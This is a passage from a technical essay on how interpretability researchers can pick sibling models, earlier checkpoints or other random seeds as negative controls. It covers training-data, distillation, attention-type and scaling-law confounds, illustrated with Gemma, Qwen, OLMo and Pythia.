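| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | A new mix | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled from the 8B and 70B | Similar recipe to Llama 3.1 |

### Training text and training settings

A model trained on more text has had more chances to learn things that rarely appear in the text. Gemma 3 27B was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B on 2 trillion. If a concept is found in the 27B but not in the 1B, the extra text could be the reason, and a 1B model trained on 14 trillion tokens might have the concept too.

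OLMo 2 has a milder version of the same problem, and its models also differ in how much training text they repeated. The pretraining mix holds about 3.9 trillion tokens. The 7B trained on that many, the 13B on 5 trillion, and the 32B on about 6 trillion, so the two larger models must have seen some of the text more than once. If the 32B recalls a fact that the 7B doesn't, that might be partly because of this repetition.

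Even when every size in a family is trained on the same tokens, the smaller models are much further along in their training relative to what they can store. Pythia's 300 billion tokens come to about 4,300 per parameter for the 70M model and 25 for the 12B. Matching siblings by tokens, by tokens per parameter and by loss gives three different comparisons.

The same training text can also affect models of different sizes differently. Near the end of training, the Llama team added the training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. This raised the 8B model's validation scores by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, but had almost no effect on the 405B's. A small change to the final data mix can therefore change a smaller control model considerably while leaving the larger target model almost unchanged.

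Developers also change the training settings with size. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes between updates. *The COUNT* (2026) trains a ladder of OLMo-style models with a peak learning rate of

0.00235 × (N / 108,000,000)^(−1/3)

where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large gets half the rate. The batch grows from 262,144 tokens for the 60M model to 1,572,864 for the 1B. In Llama 3.1 the peak rate falls from 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 8B to 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the 405B. OLMo 2 doesn't follow any such pattern: the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B, 9 × 10⁻⁴ for the 13B and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32B.

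The number of updates a model receives depends on its batch size as well as its token count. OLMo 2 7B used batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while the 13B and 32B used 2,048 sequences of the same length. Dividing pretraining tokens by batch size gives about 930,000 updates for the 7B, 596,000 for the 13B and 722,000 for the 32B, so the 7B had the most updates despite training on the least text. For a given number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer but less noisy updates, and either difference could affect whether and when a model learns a rare pattern.

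A researcher who trains models from scratch can use the same batch size and learning-rate schedule for every model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) does this for OLMo-style models labelled 4M to 4B. But a learning rate that suits the 4B model may suit the 4M model poorly, which would make the 4M look less capable for a reason other than its size. Batch size seems less of a concern. Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times the usual size for their models under a billion parameters, found no convergence problems, and matched the benchmark performance of Meta's OPT models of equal size.

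### Width and depth

The number in a model's name is a rough guide to its size. Embeddings make up about 30% of the parameters in Gemma 3 1B but only 5% in the 27B, so the larger model has 37 times as many non-embedding parameters, rather than 27 times. Pythia 12B has about 600 times as many non-embedding parameters as Pythia 70M. Biderman and colleagues recommend using the non-embedding count for most analyses.

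Width and depth usually grow together, and both roughly quadruple from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B. Each layer can use what earlier layers computed, so a mechanism with many successive steps needs enough layers to carry them out. Width limits how much information the residual stream can carry at once, and it also affects how well probes work. If a mechanism is absent from a sibling that is both narrower and shallower, the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

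A few pairs in the table come close to separating width from depth. Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B have the same 28 layers, number of attention heads, token budget and kind of post-training, but the 1.7B is twice as wide. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B also differ in width but not in depth or number of heads, though their learning rates differ somewhat. OLMo 2 13B and 32B have the same width, and the 32B has 24 more layers, but it also uses a different kind of attention.

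A smaller model can have more layers than a larger sibling. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, while Pythia 1B has 16. In Qwen2.5, the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B has 28.

### Small models made from larger ones

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the token that comes next in the text. In distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to the possible next tokens. For example, in a story where Anna's ball is moved from the basket to the box while she is out, the next sentence might begin "Anna looks for her ball in the". The text provides only the answer "basket". A teacher might assign 90% to "basket" and 7% to "box", from which the student can also learn how strongly the teacher's prediction depends on Anna's false belief. Google used distillation throughout Gemma 3's pretraining, sampling 256 tokens from the teacher's distribution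 at each position.

Distillation makes a sibling model harder to use as a negative control. If the teacher represents beliefs, the student trains on targets that depend on that representation. The student may then learn a similar representation, or a shortcut that gives similar outputs. The technical reports include no test that distinguishes these possibilities. A positive result in a distilled sibling could therefore mean that the probe responds to an artifact, or that the sibling inherited the trait. A null result is less ambiguous, because distillation should make the trait more likely to appear in the student.

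A smaller model can inherit from a larger one more directly through pruning. Meta removed parts of Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, adjusted the remaining weights, and used the outputs of the 8B and 70B as training targets to recover performance. Llama 3.2 1B therefore started with weights from the 8B, and some of the 8B's circuits may have survived largely intact. It would be a poor negative control for the 8B and a doubtful one for the 70B. The base version of the 8B is a better control for the 70B or 405B, since it was neither pruned from a larger model nor trained on a larger model's outputs during pretraining. Its instruction-tuned version is less suitable because Meta used the 405B to improve the smaller models during post-training.

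### Unequal post-training

The Qwen3 models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, but their post-training differed substantially. Qwen3-32B went through four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, further fine-tuning so that users could switch the reasoning off, and general reinforcement learning. For models of 14B and below, the developers replaced these stages with distillation. Each small model first trained on a larger model's answers, then generated its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that Qwen3-32B or the 235B model assigned to them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* found that, for small models, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning and used less compute.

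Suppose a researcher thinks that reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-32B a habit of checking its answers, and uses the 8B as a control. If the 8B lacks the habit, the cause could be its smaller size or its lack of reinforcement learning. If the 8B has the habit, it may have learned it from a teacher model that did go through reinforcement learning. Comparing base models would avoid both problems, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers never released a base version of Qwen3-32B.

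Ettinger and colleagues released the 7B and 32B models of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, with their data, code and intermediate stages. This makes it easier to compare the two sizes at the same stage of training, whether after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B had a longer run of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 Think 32B, so the original release is the better match for the 7B.

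### Earlier releases

An earlier model in the same family can also differ in training data and architecture. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the developers doubled the number of training tokens, increased the number of languages from 29 to 119, and changed how attention layers normalise their inputs. They also used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code for training Qwen3, so Qwen3 learned partly from models that a researcher might use as its controls.

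Sometimes one model in a family has components with no counterpart in another. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 design as three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent alternative to standard attention, followed by one layer of full attention. So three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 have no ordinary attention heads to compare with those of Qwen3.

An earlier release isn't reliably weaker than a later one unless the two models are the same size. According to the Qwen3 report, the Qwen3-8B base model performs about as well as the Qwen2.5-14B base model.

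### Attention type and "Architecture, Not Scale"

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that one of these differences, the type of attention, predicts what circuits look like better than size does. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens, and copies value vectors mainly from the tokens that match best. In multi-head attention every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. With h query heads and n shared sets, r = h/n heads belong to each group, and head i computes

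softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

and d is the dimension of a head. Whatever removes the values V_g affects all r heads at once.

Venkatesh tested three circuits in three Pythia models with multi-head attention (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B) and three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B). The first circuit completes sentences like the "Mary and John" example (500 sentences per model). The second, made of induction heads, continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text (200 sequences of random tokens). The third recalls facts, such as the capital of France (493 facts).

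Venkatesh measured concentration by ablating heads in order of importance and counting how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to task performance. Facts were tested in two conditions, one with all the facts that a given model could recall and one with only the facts that every model in its family could recall.

| Model | Names | Repeated patterns | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
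|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower in every column, and neither family shows a steady trend with size across the three tasks. (Pythia 160M did worse than chance on repeated patterns, so it had no working circuit to measure. For Qwen2.5 0.5B the paper is inconsistent about facts, with one ablation in its table and eight in its text.)

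Some of the gap may come from how heads are counted. The five most important heads for names in each Qwen2.5 model are neighbours from a single group, and Venkatesh explains that ablating one shared set disables a whole group of query heads. If each Qwen2.5 ablation removes a group, it removes six or seven query heads, while a Pythia ablation removes one. Names would then take six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia, and repeated patterns would take up to 42 in Qwen2.5 7B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Qwen2.5's advantage would disappear for both tasks but remain for facts, except against Pythia 6.9B, where facts take 4 heads.

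The location of the Qwen2.5 bottleneck raises another doubt. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important heads for both names and facts are in the first layer, and in the 1.5B the same head ranks first for both tasks. Every later layer builds on the first, so ablating a head there may damage the model's handling of text in general. As a negative control, Venkatesh ablated a random middle-layer head, which did no harm. This shows that ablation isn't always destructive, but showing that the first-layer head belongs to a circuit for names or facts would require ablating it and testing the model on an unrelated task.

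Venkatesh measured stability by checking whether the same heads ranked highest for facts in both conditions. They did in Qwen2.5, but the top head moved from layer 4 to layer 16 in Pythia 6.9B and from layer 12 to layer 23 in Pythia 1.4B. Greater overlap between the conditions could explain at least part of Qwen2.5's greater stability. The shared facts made up 230 of the 330 that Qwen2.5 7B knew, but only 84 of the 357 that Pythia 6.9B knew. In Pythia 160M, where they made up 84 of 91, the count was 135 in both conditions.

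Even perfect measurements of the six models couldn't separate the effect of attention type from that of family, because every multi-head model was a Pythia and every grouped-query model was a Qwen2.5. If the six were independent, the three Qwen2.5 models would have the three lowest counts by chance one time in 20. But each trio shares a recipe, so the models aren't independent and the comparison is closer to one recipe against another. Qwen2.5 trained on about 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, and the two families had different prompt formats for facts. Venkatesh acknowledges that data, tokenizer and training recipe also differ, but considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation and says that isolating its effect would take matched models trained with and without it.

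OLMo 2 allows an easier partial test, because its attention type changes between the 13B and the 32B. If circuits became much more concentrated between those two models but not between the 7B and the 13B, attention type would be a more likely explanation than it is now. The same change complicates using the 7B as a control for the 32B. The 32B has 40 query heads per layer in groups of five, so an ablation that silences one head in the control can silence five in the target.

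### A worked example with Gemma 3

Suppose the false-belief probe scores 0.95 on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B and 0.52 on the instruction-tuned 1B, and the researcher wants to attribute the gap to size. At least six other explanations are available, each with a comparison that would remove it or make it less plausible:

- The 27B had 14 trillion training tokens and the 1B had 2 trillion. The 12B had 12 trillion, so comparing it with the 27B nearly removes this difference. A checkpoint of the 27B from 2 trillion tokens would be better still, but developers of open-weight models usually release only the finished ones.
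- The 27B trained on images, and on texts of up to 128,000 tokens where the 1B stopped at 32,000. The 4B shares both features with the 27B and can replace the 1B.
- Post-training had different effects on the two models. The researcher can run the probe on the pretrained versions.
- The 27B learned the concept from its teacher and would have lacked it otherwise. No comparison within Gemma 3 can rule this out, because Google distilled every size. Repeating the study on OLMo 2 would.
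- The 1B can't follow the stories at all. Simple questions about where the ball is would reveal this.
- The probe works badly on a model with about a fifth of the width. A positive control in the 1B, on a property about as subtle as a false belief, would test this.

Using the 12B as the control would avoid most differences other than size, but the 12B is also the sibling most likely to have the concept of false belief. If it does, it isn't a negative control. The 1B is more likely to lack the concept, but it has the most other differences from the 27B. This trade-off exists in any family where the training recipe changes with size.

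Running the probe on all four Gemma 3 sizes helps separate the effect of size from some of the other differences. If the result jumps between the 1B and the 4B, the cause could also be images, context length or a doubling of the training tokens. A jump between the 4B and the 12B would coincide with a tripling of the tokens. Only a jump between the 12B and the 27B would point mainly to size. The researcher could then check whether OLMo 2 shows a similar jump between its 7B and 13B models, which were trained without a teacher and use the same type of attention.

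### Suites with shared data

Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia to avoid most of these problems. They trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the same documents in the same order, the same batch size and the same number of updates. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model, and trained all eight sizes again on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates so that researchers can check whether a difference between sizes remains when the data change.

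*Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* examines whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in the training text. After about 45% of training, a correlation appeared in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but it stayed largely absent from the smaller ones. A difference in data could produce such a result in Gemma 3, but not in Pythia, where all the models had processed the same text at any given step. Learning rate, depth, width and tokens per parameter could still have contributed.

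Public data and code also let researchers experiment with training. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Each resulting model differs from the original in a single known respect, which is not true of any pair of released siblings.

Pythia's consistent design makes it less representative of current models. To keep the sizes comparable, the team ran attention and MLP layers in parallel in all of them, although developers don't generally recommend this below 6 billion parameters. Pythia also stops at 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 was trained on 120 times as many tokens. Because Pythia has no post-training, researchers can't use it to study behaviours that depend on instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are much closer to current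 practice and nearly as open, but in both families the sizes differ in training tokens, training settings and type of attention. Researchers generally have to rule out more of these differences, one at a time, when they choose a family that better represents the models people use.

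## Earlier checkpoints, training length and random seeds

An earlier checkpoint of the target avoids most of the differences between released siblings. It has the same architecture as the target, started from the same random weights, and processed the same documents in the same order up to the point where it was saved.

The false-belief probe might work on a finished model but fail on a copy saved a tenth of the way through training. Size and architecture can't explain the gap, because they didn't change. But the rest of training changed much more than the model's concept of false belief, and any of those changes could explain it.

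### What changes during training

The learning rate changes during training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes the schedule of the Pythia models, in which the rate rises for 1,430 updates and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak at update 143,000. At update 14,000, the rate is still about 98% of its peak. The weights of a checkpoint from that stage are still changing a lot, while those of the finished model have settled.

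The directions that probes read also change during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, on checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured the angle between probes from neighbouring checkpoints, where 0° means identical directions. The angle grew until about update 1,000, stayed high until about 10,000, and shrank to around 20° by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. A probe from the finished model may fail on an early checkpoint only because the direction has moved. Training a new probe on each checkpoint avoids this problem.

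The scale of the activations also changes during training. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) measured how far the residual stream vectors of Pythia-1B extend in the direction where they extend least. The ratio of this extent in the last layer to that in the embeddings was about 12 at update 1, 299 at update 50,000, and 206 at the end of training. Most probes include a penalty on large weights, and smaller activations need larger weights to produce the same output. The same penalty therefore restricts a probe more on an early checkpoint, unless the researcher rescales the activations at each checkpoint.

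Rescaling doesn't help much with massive activations, which are single entries in the residual stream that are far larger than all the others. They appear and grow during training, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). To limit their influence, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) drops the first 16 tokens and the last token of each document, along with any token whose vector is more than eight times as long as the median.

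An early checkpoint is worse than the final model at nearly everything. In the *PolyPythias* experiments, probe scores began to rise around update 1,000 and were close to their final level by update 10,000, 7% of the way through training. A checkpoint from before update 1,000 is therefore not much better as a control than a network with random weights. One from after update 10,000 is a more demanding control because it contains most of the grammatical and topical information that a probe could mistake for a concept. However, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that a checkpoint can encode information that its outputs don't express, so this later checkpoint may also encode the concept itself.

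### Three ways to pair models of different sizes

A researcher who wants to compare sizes, and has checkpoints of both models, must decide which checkpoint of one to set against which checkpoint of the other. There are three common choices:

- Equal steps. Both models have had the same number of updates and, if the batches are the same, the same text. The larger model usually has a lower loss by then.
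- Equal tokens per parameter. Both models have had the same amount of text relative to their size. The larger model has had more text in total.
- Equal loss. Both models predict text equally well on average. The larger model has had less text.

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To see how far apart the three choices are, take a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, both from a suite that stops at 300 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to more than 400 training runs, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published coefficients fitted the data badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. They recovered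 240 of the runs from a figure and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

For the 1-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.132 = 2.306. With 7 billion parameters the size term is only 0.182, so the loss reaches 2.306 when the data term falls to about 0.31, at about 30 billion tokens. The larger model therefore matches the finished smaller one's loss after a tenth of the text. In Pythia, where Biderman and colleagues used about 2.1 million tokens per update, that is close to update 14,000.

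| Pairing | Tokens for the 1-billion model | Tokens for the 7-billion model | Predicted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 300 billion | 300 billion | 2.306 and 2.131 |
| Equal tokens per parameter | 43 billion | 300 billion | 2.444 and 2.131 |
| Equal loss | 300 billion | 30 billion | 2.306 and 2.306 |

A researcher can match the two models by loss only by using an early checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter model can't get below a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174 however much text it trains on, and the finished 7-billion-parameter model is at 2.131. The early checkpoint may not yet have the mechanism that prompted the study. If it does, and the smaller model lacks it at the same loss, then better prediction in general can't explain the difference.

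The figure of 30 billion is a rough guide. Hoffmann and colleagues' own unrounded coefficients give about 39 billion. Both fits describe finished runs, whereas a checkpoint taken a tenth of the way through a long run still has a high learning rate and probably a higher loss than the formula predicts, which would delay the match. The smaller model's loss may also be higher than predicted, which would have the opposite effect by making it easier to match. That model was trained on 300 tokens per parameter, when the best use of compute is around 20, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fits to typical runs overestimate the benefit of extra data in very long ones.

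The formula itself is also in doubt. *Skaling* (2026) reports that a version in which size and data interact extrapolates better than one that only adds their effects. The coefficients also depend on the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a constant of 1.857 for one set of runs on Wikipedia and 1.367 for runs on another corpus, Cosmopedia. A researcher can use the formula to choose which checkpoints to download, but should then measure the loss of each on the same held-out text.

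Studies of loss curves support matching tokens per parameter. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the curves of differently sized models coincide almost exactly after rescaling, as long as each model is trained for the length that makes the best use of its compute. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that, at the scale of language models, this requires the same tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule and optimiser timescale at every size. Checkpoints from a fixed 300-billion-token run don't meet all these requirements. On Pythia's schedule, the 1-billion-parameter model at 43 billion tokens would be at about 96% of its peak learning rate, and the finished 7-billion-parameter model at 10%.

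### Whether equal loss means equal behaviour

Two large studies suggest that models with the same loss behave similarly. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) examined checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and matched the checkpoints by perplexity (the exponential of the loss). At equal perplexity, models of different sizes made similar predictions for individual tokens and had nearly the same average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

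For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. On each of 12 English and Chinese benchmarks, checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. On four of the benchmarks, made up of exam questions and mathematics problems, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. They also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and found the same pattern. They warn that losses are comparable only between models with the same corpus and tokenizer, which rules out most comparisons between releases.

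Xia and colleagues also found an exception, in which models differed even at equal perplexity. They generated text by favouring words to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. Early in training, models of every size assigned such text increasing probability. That probability later fell in the larger models but not in the smallest.

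The main evidence against matching by loss comes from probes. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost down to it. Larger models then had nearly the same loss as smaller ones, but linear probes on their activations scored 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points higher on three kinds of text. Probe accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

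Du and colleagues reply that this happens only near the minimum, and that large language models are far from it. They add that they study prompted models, while such work concerns fine-tuned ones. But Liu and colleagues got the same result with linear probes, which don't change the model. Their probe result matters more to interpretability researchers than the benchmark results, which concern outputs. Nobody has shown that two models of different sizes with equal loss on ordinary text are equally easy to probe.

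*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Models of all sizes went through the same phases, relying on longer word sequences as training went on. This is good evidence about average predictions, but a mechanism for false belief would affect very few words and could easily fall within the unexplained variation.

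*Learning to Read Out* describes training runs whose losses differed by more than a nat (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) after 128 updates but ended up similar. It cautions that similar losses don't necessarily mean identical models. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained the two small convolutional networks in each pair differently, then gave both the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy. They still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, and their internal representations still differed according to their training histories. These networks are very different from language models, but the result is a direct counterexample to the idea that models with equal performance must have the same internals.

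Two models with equal loss can also have opposite strengths. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill capacity-hungry if, for a fixed amount of compute, it is learned best with more parameters and less text than would minimize average loss, and data-hungry if it is learned best with fewer parameters and more text. In the worked example, the 7-billion-parameter model has the same loss as the 1-billion-parameter model but has used about 70% as much compute, with more parameters and less text. It would probably be better at capacity-hungry skills and worse at data-hungry ones.

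### Previous-token heads in Pythia

Pairing by equal steps has a problem of its own, which is that larger models may acquire the same mechanism sooner. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this on one of the simplest mechanisms in a transformer, an attention head that attends to the previous token. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is

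R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i−1), summed over i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, i−1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. A head that always looks back exactly one token scores 1.

Trott calculated this score for every head in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size, 16 checkpoints and ten short stories. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model. In all four sizes, the score began to climb around update 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the number of updates, without size or seed, accounted for 95% of the variation. The trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

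The remaining differences depended on size, with the score starting to rise earlier, rising more steeply and reaching a higher peak in larger models. The peak increased by 0.07 per unit of log parameter count (standard error 0.01). The learning rate probably does not explain the earlier start, because the larger Pythia models have lower peak learning rates, which should slow them down.

Suppose the best head in the 410-million model passes a score of 0.5 at update 800, and the best head in the 14-million model does so at update 1,600. (Both update numbers are invented.) A researcher would find the head only in the larger model at update 1,000, but in both models at update 2,000. The smaller model would look like a clean negative control at update 1,000, even though it develops the head later. With a strict threshold, this error could persist throughout training, because the smaller model's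 score peaks lower and might never reach the threshold. To distinguish a late mechanism from a missing one, the researcher can plot both models' scores over training instead of comparing them at one step.

Trott measured only where the heads attend and ran no ablations, so the study doesn't show that the heads do the same job in every model. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 updates, so only four cover the rise after that. But other mechanisms seem to form on a similar timetable. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues in which several circuits formed between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training in Pythia models, regardless of size. A delay in smaller models may also extend beyond attention heads. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which training texts contributed most to learning in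 six Pythia sizes, and suggests that smaller models may go through similar phases more slowly.

Comparing models at equal steps is reasonable late in training, when such delays have had time to disappear. Pythia also has a few irregularities. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* excludes Pythia-1B from its comparisons between sizes, partly because EleutherAI trained it with a different number format after a sudden jump in its loss, and partly because one of its published checkpoints is faulty.

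### Random seeds

A released model comes from one training run, and another run with the same recipe would have produced a somewhat different model. To measure how different, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more versions of each of the five smallest Pythia models, for a total of ten per size including the originals. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so comparing these models can't separate the two effects.

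Benchmark accuracy was mostly stable across seeds. The two exceptions were among the ten 410-million-parameter models, and both had sudden jumps in their loss. A statistical summary of their weights diverged from that of the other eight long before their accuracy fell. A researcher who happened to use one of these two as a control might have blamed its unusually weak performance on its size.

Models trained from different seeds gave different answers even when their accuracy was similar. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, probably because all the models were giving the same wrong answers, and then settled at about 0.5.

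Small models may vary more across random seeds than large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. During training, the models' predictions first grew more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models went through this last phase faster, and the smallest never entered it. A single small model is therefore a poorer guide to other models of its size than a single large model is.

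### Abilities that appear in some runs only

For some abilities, the differences between seeds are all-or-nothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between. More runs succeeded as size increased. The smallest models with any successful runs had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

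Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5. For each model size, they made 80 runs in which they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One scored near 0% and didn't produce answers in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence of how often whole training runs diverge than the addition experiment, because the runs shared most of their starting weights and the split mainly concerns the answer format.

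The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so scoring answers as right or wrong didn't cause the split. The training losses of the 80 runs, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same loss when only one has the ability, and matching models by loss wouldn't reveal this difference.

A single small model can lack an ability by chance. Suppose that half of all training runs learn some ability, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 7 billion. If a researcher finds the ability in a 7-billion model and looks for it in one 1-billion sibling, there is a 50% chance that the sibling lacks it, even though size makes no difference. If ten 1-billion models trained with different seeds all lacked the ability, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 26% of such runs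 learn it, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. With only one seed, the researcher could rule out only rates above 95%.

An ability that is missing by chance complicates claims about scale but is useful for testing a probe. If some seeds of one model have learned an ability and others haven't, the unsuccessful ones make good negative controls because they have the same size, architecture, learning-rate schedule and amount of training text as the successful ones. A probe that scores equally well on both groups isn't detecting the ability. The researcher would still have to exclude runs that went wrong in general, such as the two 410-million-parameter Pythia models.

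### Small models that decline late in training

The final checkpoint of a small model isn't always its best. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from the Pythia training corpus. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the loss rose again late in training. Pythia-160M's best checkpoint correctly answered 79.6% of the questions in SciQ, a science benchmark, while its final checkpoint correctly answered 73.4%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 38%.

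At around the same time, the last-layer activations of the models with 160 million parameters or fewer degenerated. Their average cosine similarity rose abruptly, meaning that vectors for different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. Godey and colleagues attribute this to the models' width. The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the rank of that matrix can't exceed the width. A narrow model therefore can't represent all the combinations of next-token probabilities that real text requires. To test this explanation, they trained new output layers of restricted rank on several larger models. Predictions became noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. The experiment shows that a low-rank output layer worsens predictions, but the evidence that it causes the sudden decline is only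 that the decline coincides with the degeneration of the activations.

A researcher who uses the finished Pythia-160M as a control could get a null result because of this decline. The probe might have worked on an earlier checkpoint, or on a layer before the last. Probe scores in the smallest models also fell late in training in the *PolyPythias* experiments. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is therefore a better control than the final one, although the learning rate won't have finished falling by that point.

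Godey and colleagues didn't study late-training decline in current small models such as Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B. These models have widths slightly above 1,000 but were trained on far more text than Pythia. When a developer releases only the final weights, researchers can't check whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

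## Showing that the control model lacks the behaviour

Researchers usually get independent evidence that a sibling lacks a mechanism from a behavioural test that it fails. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter model has to complete "Anna looks for her ball in the" after stories in which the ball moves from the basket to the box. In half of the stories Anna sees the move, and in the other half she doesn't. The model always answers "box", so it is right half the time. There are four possible reasons:

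- The model has no mechanism. Nothing in it tracks what Anna believes.
- The mechanism is weak. The model represents Anna's belief, but too faintly or unreliably to affect the answer, much as some small models have partly formed planning mechanisms.
- The model lacks an auxiliary skill. It might represent the belief but be unable to follow the instructions or use the required format.
- The metric hides partial success. The probability of "basket" might be 10% when Anna sees the move and 40% when she doesn't. "Box" would still win every time, although the probabilities separate the two kinds of story perfectly.

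Only the first case would make the sibling a negative control. In the other three, a probe that succeeds on the sibling may be detecting a real representation of belief.

### Metrics with thresholds

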